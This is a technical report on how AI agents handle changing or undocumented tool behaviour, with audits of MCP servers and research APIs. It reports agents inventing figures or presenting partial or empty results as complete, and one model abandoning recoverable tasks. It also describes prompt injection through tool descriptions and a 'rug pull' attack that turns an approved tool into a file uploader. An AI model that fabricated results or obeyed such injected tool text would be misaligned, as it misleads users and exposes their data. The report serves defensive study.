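# Robustness of AI agents to changes in tool interfaces and undocumented tool behaviour

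## How an agent learns what a tool does

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling software tools over several steps. For example, it might search a database, read the results, and then edit a file or send a message. The model cannot inspect the programs behind these tools, so it relies on a short text about each one and on the results of its own calls. It often comes to depend on details that nobody promised to keep the same, such as the name of a field or the order of search results. In this report, an agent is robust if it still does its task correctly when such a detail changes, or when its understanding of the tool was wrong from the start. An agent that is not robust may stop, report a wrong result as true, or send a request to a place that nobody approved.

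Software engineers have long dealt with a version of this problem, which they call API compatibility. An API, or application programming interface, is the set of calls through which one program uses another. The difference now is that the caller is an AI agent.

### One call from start to finish

Suppose that a museum offers agents a tool for searching its catalogue. The example is invented, and the tool's whole definition is this:

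```json
{
  "name": "search_catalogue",
  "description": "Count the museum's objects that match the given filters, and list them.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "material": {"type": "string", "description": "What the object is made of"},
      "period": {"type": "string", "description": "Historical period, e.g. roman"},
      "limit": {"type": "integer", "description": "How many records to list"}
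    }
  }
}
```

The description is the plain-English sentence, and the schema is the formal list of arguments below it. A user asks an agent how many Roman glass objects the museum holds, and the right answer is 312.

The model calls the museum through the harness, an ordinary program that executes the model's tool calls and returns the results. The harness first sends the model the user's question and the definition above, both as text. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* says that the company's software inserts tool definitions into the system message (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) in a syntax the model was trained on. Anthropic's *Define tools* gives the template that the company's software uses to build a similar prompt. The tools that the model receives at one time form the candidate set from which it has to choose.

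The model then writes a call, also as text, consisting of the tool's name and the arguments `{"material": "glass", "period": "roman"}`. *Better Models*, a July 2026 post about a coding harness called Pi, explains that the model has seen many examples of the format in training and emits a string that the surrounding software interprets as a call. The software can check the string against the schema afterwards, or use strict decoding, which restricts the model's output during generation to calls that the schema allows.

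If the call passes, the harness sends it to the catalogue, receives a count of 312 and some records, and adds them to the conversation. The model then reads the conversation and either answers the user or writes another call. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes this as a loop that continues for as long as the model keeps requesting tools. The page also states that the model receives the tool's schema and result, but never the code that implements the tool.

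An agent therefore has only the tool's definition, the results so far, and any habits from its training on other tools. Anthropic calls a detailed description by far the most important factor in how well a model uses a tool, though this is a vendor's advice and comes without measurements. OpenAI suggests that developers ask whether an intern could use the function correctly given only what the model got. An intern at the museum would have to ask whether "Roman" works with a capital letter, whether there is a fixed list of materials, and how long the list of records can be.

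### What an MCP server adds

In the simplest arrangement, one developer writes both the harness and the tool definitions and can change them together. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard introduced in 2024, separates the two jobs. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to any agent whose harness follows the protocol. The first version of MCP already defined a tool by its name, description and input schema. The harness sends the server a `tools/list` request, puts the returned definitions into the model's context, and later sends a `tools/call` request with the tool name and arguments the model wrote. The museum can therefore publish its tool once, and a harness can use it even if the harness's developer doesn't know about the museum.

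The museum can also rewrite the definition at any time. The current specification page, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), allows the list of tools to change over time and to differ with the caller's permissions. A server that supports change notices should send one to subscribed harnesses when its list changes, but the notice doesn't include the changes, so the harness has to fetch the list again to find them. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) states that since the July 2026 revision the list may no longer vary between connections, which removes one way a tester and a user could receive different tools from the same server. If the museum changes how its search works but leaves the definition alone, the list stays the same and the server has no change to report.

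The protocol's maintainers leave at least twelve months between deprecating a protocol feature and removing it. Lane (2026), in *MCP Wrote Itself the Deprecation Policy It Has Not Written for You*, looked for an equivalent policy for individual tools and found none. A publisher can mark a whole server as deprecated in the public registry, but not an individual tool on it.

### What the museum promised and what callers can observe

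The documented contract of the catalogue is what its description and schema promise, and that is very little: a caller may filter by material and period, and gets a count and a list. Anyone who uses the tool for an afternoon will learn a good deal more:

- The list starts with the newest acquisitions.
- It never exceeds 50 records, whatever `limit` the caller asks for.
- An unrecognised period produces the error "Unknown period".
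- An unrecognised material produces a count of zero.
- The search ignores any filter whose name it does not know.

The museum promised none of this, though it could have put more into the contract. For example, *Tools*, a guide from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, includes a sample search tool whose schema names the three permitted document categories and caps the number of results at 100. The server library checks each call against the schema before the tool's own code runs.

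Programmers rely on behaviour that an interface doesn't promise. Hyrum Wright, a Google engineer who spent years on changes to low-level infrastructure, observed that once an interface has enough users, every observable behaviour of the system will have somebody depending on it, whatever the contract promises. Titus Winters named this observation Hyrum's law.

The law describes software that people write. A script might assume that the first record in the museum's list is the latest acquisition. That assumption sits in a particular line of code, so if the museum starts to sort by title, the script goes wrong in the same way on every run until somebody repairs the line. A model's assumption is not written in any line of code, and it can arise in one session, because the model has read two lists in date order and expects a third, and be absent from the next. It can also come from training on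 other tools, and the catalogue may never have behaved that way. The law's condition about the number of users also applies less neatly to agents, because one agent that words its calls differently from run to run will trigger catalogue behaviour that a hundred fixed scripts never reach.

Conventional clients and models also respond differently when the interface changes. If the museum renames `period` to `era`, a conventional client keeps sending `period` and breaks, while a model that receives the new schema can switch to `era` without visible disruption. Lane accepts this, giving the example of a field renamed from `qty` to `quantity`, but argues that agents cope worse than people with changes of meaning, price or permission. He says a person who meets an unexpected refusal files a ticket, while an agent retries or quietly stops producing the outcome. This is plausible, but it is a judgement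 from long experience with APIs, since Lane counted registry entries and ran no agents.

Even the easy case depends on the model receiving the new schema in time and without conflicting examples. The harness may have cached the old tool list (the sample response in the MCP specification gives the list a lifetime of five minutes), or the conversation may already contain a dozen successful calls with `period`. The model may then guess or keep using the old name, and the result depends on how the catalogue handles a filter it does not recognise.

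### Kinds of change

*Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy, 2026) represents what a model is shown of a tool as a triple, *I* = (*d*, *s*, *C*), where *d* is the description, *s* the schema and *C* the candidate set. Interface drift is an operation Δ = δ<sub>C</sub> ∘ δ<sub>s</sub> ∘ δ<sub>d</sub>, in which each δ edits one of the three without changing what the tool does. A tool can drift even when its own definition stays identical, because *C* includes the other candidate tools. The notation does not cover changes in what the tool does (behaviour drift) or in where the call goes.

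| What changes | In the catalogue | The text that the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| Description | The museum adds an example that still uses an old filter name | Changes |
| Schema | `period` becomes `era` | Changes |
| Candidate set | A second tool, `search_loans`, appears with a similar description | Changes, but not in the entry for `search_catalogue` |
| Behaviour | The Roman period now includes objects of uncertain date, and the count rises from 312 to 340 | Stays the same |
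| Destination | The call goes to another server with a tool of the same name | Can stay the same |

Changing a tool's description is harmless to a conventional client but can affect an agent. As Lane points out, the description is part of the prompt that the model uses to decide whether and how to call the tool. If an editor at the museum rewrites one sentence, the behaviour of every agent that uses the catalogue may change, and software that compares schemas will find no difference. Because descriptions enter the prompt, they also make prompt injection possible, in which a model follows text from an outside source as if its user had written it.

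Once a harness connects to several servers, any one developer has little control over which tools the agent can choose from. OpenAI loosely suggests offering fewer than twenty functions at the start of a turn, but any connected server can add more.

A tool's name may not identify the server that a call will go to. Under the Model Context Protocol specification, tool names should be unique within a server but need not be unique across servers, and server names may not be unique either. The specification advises harnesses that combine servers to add a distinguishing prefix to tool names. Without one, two museums' `search_catalogue` tools would have the same name, and an agent could send its query, including any private details, to the wrong museum.

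Real updates usually combine changes from more than one row of the table. The taxonomy in *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026), which draws on the version histories of 515 MCP servers, includes many composite patterns, such as a rewritten description with a new optional parameter, or a new tool with edits to the descriptions of neighbouring tools. If an agent starts to fail after such an update, it is impossible to tell from the update alone which change caused the failure.

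### Loud and silent failures

If the agent still sends `period` after the museum has renamed it `era`, the kind of failure it meets depends on how the server handles unknown parameters. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) notes that API designers distinguish strict handling, where the server rejects unknown parameters, from lenient handling, where it ignores them.

In a loud failure, the tool returns an explicit error. A strict catalogue might answer "Unknown filter: period. Accepted filters: material, era, limit." The model reads the message, corrects the call and gets its 312 in one more step. Some error messages don't explain how to fix the call. In the household simulation ALFWorld, *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026) renames the tool `Go` to `NavigateTo`, and a call in the old form returns only "Invalid tool format".

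MCP distinguishes protocol errors, such as a call to a tool that does not exist, from tool execution errors, which come back as results with a flag named `isError`. Model Context Protocol's *Input validation errors as tool execution errors*, a proposal that the maintainers have since adopted, moved invalid arguments from protocol errors to tool execution errors so that models could read the error message and try again. This matters because a protocol error may reach the harness but not the model. The specification leaves it to the harness whether to pass protocol errors on, and the documentation of the protocol's TypeScript library, Model Context Protocol's *Errors*, describes them as responses that the model never sees.

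A lenient catalogue ignores the unrecognised `period` filter, counts glass objects from every period, and returns 4,870. The response has a success status and a valid format, so the agent tells its user that the museum holds 4,870 Roman glass objects. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) defines a silent failure as a response with a success status whose content does not answer the request, and stresses that nothing in the response marks the failure. This can happen without any recent change to the tool, because the documentation may have given the wrong filter name from the start.

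The museum's schema does not guard against this, because JSON Schema, the format it is written in, accepts unlisted arguments unless the schema's author adds the line `"additionalProperties": false`. *Better Models* reports, from a reading of the compressed code of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, that the agent silently discards argument names it does not expect. A harness that did the same would remove the misnamed filter before the museum could reject it, even if the schema were strict.

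If the user asks about Roman bronzes but the catalogue files bronze under "copper alloy", a search for "bronze" returns nothing. Li and colleagues point out that an agent cannot tell a query that matched nothing from one the server did not understand. They consider an ignored filter more dangerous, because an empty result at least looks suspicious. The empty result may not be a silent failure as Dip and colleagues define it, because they judge a result against the request as sent, and the catalogue lists no object with the material "bronze". Li and colleagues count it as one if an accepted term would have returned records. The two definitions can therefore give different failure rates for the same tool, although the user gets a wrong answer either way.

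Sometimes the agent is at fault. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of the scientific tool collection ToolUniverse, describes an agent that mistook one page of results from a clinical-trials register for the complete set. An agent could easily make the same mistake with the museum's results, which are capped at 50 records, even though the same response includes the correct count.

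### What different kinds of evidence can establish

Audits send deliberately flawed calls to live tools and show how those tools responded at the time, but they do not by themselves show how often an agent would make such calls. Comparisons of successive versions show how often tools really change and what mix of changes occurs, but the changes arrive together, and some may not harm any agent. Only a controlled experiment can separate the effect of a renamed field from that of a new neighbouring tool, because it can change one thing and hold the rest constant. However, the experimenters choose the change, so it may not resemble those that occur in practice. Chattopadhyay and colleagues devised their own changes and then compared them with eleven changelog entries from the software companies Notion and Stripe, of which six matched directly. Case reports come from real work and can reveal a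 failure that nobody had thought to test for. *Better Models* describes newer Claude models adding invented fields to a file-editing call, a problem its author could reproduce only with another developer's transcripts. The report is good evidence that the failure exists but very little evidence of how common it is.

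## Audits of live tools: what they do that their documentation does not say

The museum's silent failure with `period` and `era` is easy to reproduce on a real service. An auditor requests a count with the documented filter, then with a slightly wrong filter name, then with no filter. If the wrong name gives the same count as no filter, the service has ignored the filter. Dip and colleagues did this in 2026 with 15 public research APIs. They sent only read requests, about one per second, and tried two or three plausible wrong names on each API. For example, in the gene database of the US National Center for Biotechnology Information, a correct request for human genes has `human[orgn]` inside the search term. A plausible mistake is to send `organism=human` as a separate parameter.

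Ten of the 15 APIs responded to at least one wrong name with a success status, no warning and exactly the unfiltered count. The largest error came from ChEMBL, a database of bioactive molecules, which returned 2,921,148 instead of 4,225, or 691 times the correct count. iNaturalist, which collects wildlife observations, returned 18,185 instead of 11,212. These ratios depend on the query as much as on the API, because losing a filter inflates the count most when few records match it. The smaller error may be more dangerous because 18,185 looks plausible.

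The same study also tested typos in the values of valid filters, such as a bad year or date, and requests for more records per page than the API allows. Rate limits prevented both tests on the Semantic Scholar API.

| Mistake in the request | APIs that failed silently | APIs that returned an error | APIs that did as asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong filter name | 10 of 15 | 5 | 0 |
| Typo in a filter's value | 3 of 14 | 6 | 5 |
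| Page size over the limit | 6 of 14 | 6 | 2 |

A wrong filter name is the easiest of these mistakes to catch from outside, because it is not in the API's published list of parameters. Checking that list does not catch a typo in a value. Europe PMC (a literature database), GitHub's search and iNaturalist ignored all five typos that the researchers tried on each, and Europe PMC's counts came out 19 to 40 times too large. Every record on a short page can be correct even though the list is incomplete. ClinicalTrials.gov rejected the wrong filter name but cut the oversized page short without an error, which brings the number of APIs with at least one silent failure to 11.

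Five APIs carried out the request with the typo in it, usually searching for the misspelled value and finding nothing. Dip and colleagues count this as correct behaviour. The figure for typos could be as high as eight of 14 under the broader definition that Li and colleagues use.

### Permitted values that only the description mentions

In the *SilentProbe* study of September 2026, Li and colleagues examined which parameters are likely to fail silently. One commercial people-search service uses `51,200` to mean 51 to 200 employees. It returned 28,417 people for the seniority `vp` at companies of that size, but none when the seniority was written `vice_president`. It returned 160,884 when the range was written `51-200`, exactly as many as with no range.

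For each parameter, the researchers sent a base call without it (twice, to see whether the count was stable), a call with a valid value, and calls with altered values. The alterations imitated what a language model might write, such as a synonym, different capitalisation or a hyphen in place of an underscore. The service had handled an altered value correctly if the result matched that of the valid call, and had ignored the filter if it matched that of the base call. The researchers excluded 42 parameters whose valid value did not change the result. Some of those may be filters that the vendor always ignores, so the measured rate of silent failure is more likely to be too low than too high.

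The audit scored 219 altered calls to tools from 27 vendors. Among the calls that the services did not interpret correctly, the outcome depended on where the rule about permitted values was written. When the schema contained the rule in a form that software can check, such as a list of values, all 111 calls produced an error. When only the description contained it, 44 of 61 calls failed silently.

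Every call went through Monid, a company that provides access to many vendors' APIs and checks each request against the published schema. That check produced 110 of the 111 errors, and those requests never reached a vendor. The contrast therefore shows what a schema check can catch, but not whether vendors with detailed schemas are stricter themselves. The check also doesn't reliably catch wrong parameter names. Of five endpoints that received an undeclared parameter, four ignored it and returned normal results. The authors disclose that they are affiliated with Monid, and their sample contains only read-only endpoints costing at most two cents a call.

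A separate count covered 721,320 parameters in 2,501 public API documents. Only 15.2% of the parameters had any rule that software could check, though many of the rest presumably accept free text and need no rule. In 40.1% of the documents, the prose stated at least one rule that was missing from the schema. Accepted values were listed only in prose for 0.3% of parameters in the public documents, against 2.4% at Monid. Li and colleagues suggest that the public rate is lower because software generates many public specifications from source code, while people write the descriptions meant for agents by hand.

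Twelve models from eight families, including Grok 4.6 and the older Llama 3.3, then attempted ordinary search tasks. The description of one parameter, a person's department, gave "executive" as an example but omitted the other 17 accepted terms. The models chose an unaccepted term in all 88 calls, because the service does not accept obvious words such as "engineering" and "finance". For two parameters whose descriptions listed the accepted terms, the models failed in 9 of 178 calls. Adding the list of departments to the schema cut failures on the department parameter to 0 of 89.

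The researchers also let the models continue to a final answer, and 94 of these sessions ended on an empty result. In 11 of the 94, the model tried a different value but never found one that the tool accepted. In 41% the model told the user that no such people existed, and in 12% it invented a figure. One model removed the filter and received a count of 42,619,384.

Two more vendors produced no empty results. One left its language codes undocumented, but every model guessed `en` and `fr` because those codes are a public standard. The other described a car's condition as "used or new" and omitted the accepted value for certified pre-owned cars. When asked for certified pre-owned cars, the models searched for used ones in all 23 calls and got a plausible list of the wrong cars. *SilentProbe*'s comparison of results cannot detect this error because the call is valid and the filter works, so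 an auditor has to know what the user wanted.

### Partial results that agents report as complete

The September 2026 audit *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* does take the user's purpose into account. It covers ToolUniverse, in which an agent reaches a scientific database through two layers: the database's own API, and a wrapper, a small program that presents the API to the agent as a tool. The audit counts an interaction as a silent failure if it meets three conditions:

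- The call appears to succeed.
- The returned information is incomplete, altered, ambiguous or otherwise insufficient for the task.
- Nothing adequately tells the agent or the user about the limitation.

The auditors sampled 63 databases and resources at random. A coding agent running Gemini 3 Flash read the documentation, release notes and bug reports for each, looked for contradictions, and wrote test questions to expose them. A second agent, running the small model Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, answered the questions through ToolUniverse. Each suspected failure got four more questions if the first question confirmed it and two more if it did not. Two authors then checked 198 test cases on 15 of the resources by hand and confirmed 91 failures.

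That is 46% of the test cases, but it is not ToolUniverse's failure rate, because each test targeted a suspected defect. The authors warn against reading the proportions as typical. They also say in one place that they chose the 15 resources at random, and in another that the resources had documented candidate failures. Their definition is broad, and one case they counted is an analysis that the website of ChIP-Atlas, a gene-regulation database, offers but its API does not. Dip and colleagues would not count that case, because no request received a wrong answer.

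The auditors traced 52 of the 91 failures to the APIs, 25 to the wrappers, and relatively few to the agent's reading of the results. The most frequent problem was missing data or fields. For example, the wrapper for BV-BRC, a database of bacterial and viral genomes, discards the completeness and contamination scores that the API returns, so even an agent with a larger model could not tell a good genome from a poor one.

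A small limitation of this kind can become a false statement by the end of the chain. The auditors call this silent amplification. The search tool for EMDB, an archive of electron-microscopy structures, returns at most 1,000 records, while the archive holds more than 61,000. The cap does little harm if everyone knows about it, but if an agent presents the first 1,000 matches as the archive's full holdings, it misleads the user, and any later count or comparison of the records carries the same error. In tests with a single tool, the agent generally reported obvious failures such as a refused login, but it often failed to mention that a list might be incomplete.

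Some of the errors were the agent's own. ChIP-Atlas reports the strength of a signal as −10 log<sub>10</sub>(*q*), where *q* is a measure of statistical significance, so a score of 500 means *q* = 10<sup>−50</sup>. The agent read 500 as a raw count, although the documentation gives the formula.

### Descriptions that do not match the code

Auditors with access to a tool's source code can compare the code with the tool's description. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, extracted 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers written in Python. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether each tool's description agreed with the relevant code. The researchers asked it once whether the two were consistent and once whether they were inconsistent, because the wording of the question biased the answer. A further prompt settled any disagreement between the two answers.

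The method flagged 1,907 tools (9.93%), and 35% of the servers had at least one flagged tool. Another 2,170 tools had no description at all. The most common problem, found in 35.4% of the flagged tools, was a description that overstated what the code does. About a quarter had undeclared side effects, such as changing stored data or sending it elsewhere. One tool described as a weather forecast looked up exchange rates.

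The researchers checked 400 verdicts by hand and found 8 false alarms among 200 flagged tools and 5 misses among 200 that had passed. If those error rates held for all 17,030 tools that had a description, the true share of mismatched tools would be closer to 13%, though five misses are too few for a precise correction. The study did not run the tools, so it does not show how often the mismatched code would execute in normal use.

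### Error messages for readers with a terminal

When a tool call fails with an error, whether the agent can recover depends on the message. In the *SilentProbe* audit, all 113 rejections by Monid's schema check gave the faulty parameter and its legal values, while all 14 rejections by vendors read "Invalid input: HTTP 400". *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (Xu and Wu, 2026) examines messages with advice that only a human developer can follow.

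One audit covered the 150 most-starred MCP servers on GitHub that had public source code, used an official MCP library and had been updated within the past year. It collected 3,001 error messages from the code, which OpenAI's Codex agents labelled using a written codebook. Nearly all the messages gave the cause of the failure, and 949 also gave a next step. Half of those steps were correct only under conditions that the server cannot observe, such as whether the caller has a terminal. Of the 67 next steps for credential errors, 62 were to run a terminal command, change a configuration or visit a web page. Of the 30 for rate limits, which cap how often a caller may use a service, 20 were to wait and retry, and none specified which call to repeat.

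To measure the effect on agents, Xu and Wu used tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark of simulated services in which software can check each service's final state. They replayed each task up to a chosen call, made that call fail with one of six error texts, and let the model continue from there. In September 2026, they ran five OpenAI models through 168 such scenarios, three times per error text. The models could use only the task's own tools and had no terminal, browser or clock. A trial counted as a recovery if every service ended the turn in the state that the correct calls would have produced.

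In 24 of the scenarios, the agent's login had expired. The agent had logged in earlier in the conversation and still had the login tool, so it could recover by logging in again and repeating the call. The table shows the percentage of trials in which the agent recovered.

| Model | Cause only | Cause plus terminal command | Points lost | Cause plus name of login tool | Command deleted by a filter |
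|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 76 | 58 | 18 | 85 | 86 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92 | 57 | 35 | 89 | 89 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 83 | 57 | 26 | 88 | 85 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 85 | 46 | 39 | 82 | 76 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 75 | 6 | 69 | 75 | 75 |
| Mean | 82 | 45 | 37 | 84 | 82 |

The added command was "Please run: reddit-mcp-buddy --auth", which Xu and Wu had found in a real server. GPT-6 Astra, the largest model, almost always gave up when the command was present. In 48 of its 68 failed trials, its last message left the repair to the user, although it had the login tool. Xu and Wu call this literal compliance. They argue that a model that gives more weight to written instructions treats the command as the repair and stops because it cannot run it. They cite OpenAI's developer guidance, which describes Astra as more tentative than GPT-5.6 Sol about when to stop.

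A more capable model might also stop out of caution because it notices that the command doesn't fit the tool. In the scenario that Xu and Wu print in full, the failing tool creates support tickets, but the command is for a Reddit server. Astra's closing messages fit literal compliance better, but separating the two explanations would require a test with a matching command.

The link with capability also rests on five models from one developer. Astra lost 51 points more than GPT-5.5 did (95% interval 29 to 72), so the difference is unlikely to be chance. However, the small GPT-6 Luna lost less than the older GPT-5.6 Sol, so newer models do not always lose more. The results do not carry over to coding agents, which can run a terminal command. The tested situation is also not typical of credential errors, since the server itself offered a tool that could make the repair in only 12 of the 62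 surveyed cases. In most of the rest, an agent limited to the server's tools would have been right to hand the problem to the user.

The first remedy is for the server's developer to replace the command with the name of a tool. For expired logins, this raised mean recovery from 45% to 84%, but stating the cause alone raised it to 82%, so most of the gain came from removing the command. For rate limits, the wording of the advice mattered much more. Agents recovered in 6% of trials with GitHub's "Wait before retrying." and in 88% when the message named the call to repeat. With a bare "Operation failed." they recovered in 59%, because agents that did not know about the limit often tried again. The simulated services accepted an immediate retry, but a real service might refuse it, so these recovery rates are probably too optimistic.

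The second remedy is for the agent's developer, who usually cannot edit other people's servers. A small model reads each error message before the agent does and deletes any sentence about what to do next. GPT-6 Luna did this without error on the 96 test messages. On 764 real messages in which the advice could be separated from the cause of the error, it removed the advice from 752 but left the rest of the text unchanged in only 548. Processing all 949 surveyed messages that included a next step cost nine cents.

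Removing advice from an error message helps only when the stated cause already points to the fix. When the service refused a call for lack of permission, agents that saw only the cause never recovered, while those told to use the login tool recovered in 53% of trials. Some operators might prefer that agents not recover in this case, since recovery means logging in again after a refusal. When the mistake was in the agent's own call, such as a missing field or a wrong unit, no error text changed the recovery rate by more than four percentage points compared with the bare notice.

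### How often agents meet these behaviours

Measuring how often deployed agents run into these behaviours would take records of their real calls, which none of the audits used. Dip and colleagues come closest with an experiment on nine of their APIs, in which seven open-weight models answered counting questions. With correct documentation, the models were right 92.1% of the time. With one filter name slightly wrong, they gave a wrong count 89.8% of the time. Three GPT-5.6 models were always right with the correct documentation and wrong in 57.8% of runs with the faulty version. The danger therefore depends heavily on how often documentation contains such an error, which the study did not measure. (The same paper presents SilentGuard, a safeguard that runs consistency checks on an agent's calls.)

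The rate also depends on the agent. When Li and colleagues showed models all twenty of a tool's parameters, two models filled in a value they could not have known, such as a page marker, in every call, while five others never did. An agent that fills every field it sees will run into far more undocumented limits than one that sends only what the task needs.

Audit results also depend on which tools are sampled. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, drew 400 locally installed servers at random in August 2026 and tried to start each one once, without credentials or repairs. Only 48.8% started, compared with 66.7% of a hand-picked set of 24. None of the 2,766 tools on the working servers had a fatal schema error, but a valid schema can still omit the permitted values. Some 58.8% of these tools had none of the optional labels that state, for instance, whether a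 tool can destroy data. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026), a July census of 98,291 tools on remote servers, found the label for destructive actions on 65.8% of them. Most of the tools with this label only read data, so the label added no information, and a single publisher accounted for much of this read-only group.

Servers also share code, so a high count of affected servers may come from a flaw in one library. *MCPGuard* (2026) found that the protocol's TypeScript library accepts malformed details in the opening exchange, then sent such details to 32 public servers built in TypeScript. All 32 accepted them.

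## Comparisons of tool versions: how tools change after agents adopt them

An audit describes a tool as it behaved on the day of the test. To learn how long that description stays accurate, researchers compare successive versions of the tool. These comparisons show that publishers often change the text that agents read, but they provide much less evidence on how often the tools' behaviour changes.

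### Release histories

The July 2026 benchmark *MCPEvol-Bench* compared the tools in successive releases of MCP servers. The server names came from GitHub and from two platforms that list MCP servers, Smithery and ModelScope. A search for these names in npm, the main package registry for JavaScript, yielded 1,461 packages with their past versions. Of these, 515 could be deployed, with 9,273 versions in all, or about 18 each. By the latest version, publishers had modified 32.5% of the servers' original tools and deprecated another 22.1%.

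The paper's introduction describes the 54.6% as tools "deleted or replaced", which is too strong because a modified tool may differ by only one sentence. The most common changes in the npm packages were rewritten tool descriptions and new tools. On servers hosted by Smithery, publishers more often rewrote a parameter's description or added an optional parameter. The average server also gained tools, parameters and longer descriptions over time.

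The 54.6% is also not a rate of change, because the researchers measured a server's age by its position in the release sequence, and the first and latest versions could be a few weeks or more than a year apart. The sample left out nearly two-thirds of the packages because they would not deploy, and those may have changed more than the rest or hardly at all.

The figures for remote servers come from a separate sample of 1,869 addresses on Smithery, which the researchers tested every week for three months. The share of servers that worked fell from 72.7% in the first week to 52.0% in the twelfth. The main errors were "Bad Request" (18.9%) and "Internal Server Error" (16.7%). The researchers attribute both to compatibility conflicts as the servers evolved, but the error codes alone can't establish that. A server may also return "Bad Request" because its publisher now requires a setting the tester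 didn't send, and a neglected server can fail without any update. An agent that relied on one of these servers would at least have received an explicit error.

Old releases also stop working. So many had broken dependencies that the benchmark's agent experiment used changes written by a language model instead of replaying real ones.

### What the registry records

*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) covered far more servers but had less information about each. It used the public MCP registry, a catalogue where anyone can list a server under a name. In August 2026 the registry held 21,643 servers, of which 8,900 had published more than one version since the earliest records in September 2025. Kraishan compared each version with the next on three fields: the server's description, the packages to install and the addresses of any remote endpoints. At least one field changed for 51.1%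 of the servers.

| What changed between versions | Share of the 8,900 servers |
|---|---|
| Server description | 36.4% |
| Package added | 11.1% |
| Remote endpoint added | 10.4% |
| Package removed | 9.4% |
| Remote endpoint removed | 6.6% |
| Remote endpoint moved to another host | 4.2% |

Kraishan calls a change silent if the identifiers stay the same while the meaning or the destination changes, and 40.6% of the servers had at least one such change. (These changes are not directly related to silent failures.) The definition includes every rewritten description, so it covers a corrected typo as well as the replacement of a whole service. About nine in ten of the servers with silent changes had a rewritten description. Because a description can change without the tool's behaviour changing, the 40.6% does not estimate how many servers behave differently.

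The registry does not show changes in the tools, because its format has no field for tool definitions and none of the 72,606 version records contains one. If the museum renames `period` to `era`, or starts to count objects of uncertain date as Roman, its registry entry does not change. Kraishan extracted 69,027 tool declarations from source code on GitHub, but only from one point in time, so there was no earlier version to compare them with.

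The 370 servers that moved an endpoint to another host pose a more serious problem. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine migrations, but neither the registry nor a harness can distinguish a migration from a takeover. A harness that looks up the server's address again by name will send its calls, and perhaps the user's credentials, to a host the user never approved. A harness that saved the old address will keep calling the old host, which may no longer work. A few servers publish new versions very often (one had 1,159), but they don't explain the result, because the share barely changed when Kraishan counted at most 20 version changes per server.

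Among servers that changed, the median time to the first change was zero days. Kraishan concludes that a server reviewed at installation has typically already changed that day. But the time is measured from when the publisher first lists the server, before many people can have installed it. A same-day correction to a new entry probably affects few agents, so the median is weak evidence about changes after adoption.

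Kraishan also scanned the source code of 14,353 servers for signs of weak security. Among the 6,699 with several versions, those with a silent change had 2.96 times the odds of a high-severity finding (95% interval 2.56 to 3.42). Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is not, so the findings were less than 2.96 times as common. For example, if 10% of the servers without a silent change had such a finding, about 25% of those with one would.

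The scanner looks for patterns in code, and many of its matches are false alarms. Kraishan checked 294 matches by hand, 42 from each of seven classes of weakness, and judged 165 of them real, a pooled precision of 0.56. This average gives rare and common weaknesses equal weight. Most of the high-severity findings concerned servers open to the network without proper access control, for which the precision was 0.71. After correcting for false alarms, Kraishan estimates that about 7.6% of the scanned servers have a high-severity weakness, compared with the 11.1% that the scanner flagged.

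The odds ratio of 2.96 is based on findings that were not corrected for false alarms. The true association would be stronger if false alarms were equally common in both groups, but weaker if they were more common among servers that change often. The comparison does not adjust for the size or age of the code, although Kraishan found that larger and older code bases had more findings. Kraishan suggests that frequent changes and weak security may both come from immature development practices, but does not claim a causal direction. It is reasonable to inspect a server after a silent change, but the change itself is weak evidence of harm.

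### The protocol's own revision

An agent can also lose its tools if the protocol changes or two programs implement it differently. On 28 July 2026, the maintainers of MCP released a revision that removed sessions. Previously, a harness opened a connection with a handshake, and the server could reply with a session identifier. The harness then had to send that identifier in a header with every later request, and the server could use it to store information about the conversation. *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026) proposed the removal because, after more than a year, clients still interpreted sessions differently.

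A server could end a session at any time, and the harness then had to start a new one. *MCP client wrong handling of http.NOT_FOUND in session management (stateful MCP server)*, a bug report about the code editor Cursor, quotes this rule and describes Cursor not following it after a server restart. In another report, *Cursor MCP client does not restart session on 404 Session not found*, the editor still listed the server's tools and showed the connection as ready, but every call failed with "Session not found" until the user reconnected manually. The model could not fix this because only the harness handled the session identifier. A third report, *ChatGPT does NOT echo back mcp-session-id anymore*, describes how ChatGPT stopped including the session identifier in tool calls but still included it in other requests.

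The Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that hosts MCP, describes a different danger. If a server's developer misjudged what a session covered, two conversations could share stored information, and instructions from one could influence the other. *Growing Pains*, a newsletter article published before the final release, calls stale session identifiers the most reported failure but gives no count. These accounts are good evidence that the failures happened, but not of how common they were.

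Since the revision, every request carries its own context. A tool that needs to keep state between calls returns a handle, such as a shopping cart number, which the model passes as an ordinary argument in the next call. The release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026) reports that this works better because the model can see the handle, but provides no measurements. A model can now also copy a handle incorrectly or confuse two handles.

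According to the Model Context Protocol's list of changes, a harness must now resend a call as a new request if the response stream breaks. If the tool had already placed an order before the connection broke, the repeated call might place it a second time unless the tool checks for duplicates, and whether it does may well be undocumented.

### Rug pulls and the limits of one approval

Unlike the changes described so far, a rug pull requires bad intent. A publisher, or an intruder who has taken over the server, makes a harmful change to a tool after the user has approved it. *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) gives the example of a tool that sets a new desktop wallpaper every day. The user lets it access the internet and change the wallpaper. Weeks later, the publisher alters the program behind the tool so that it also searches the user's documents for financial files and uploads them.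 The tool keeps its name and version number, so the user isn't asked to approve it again.

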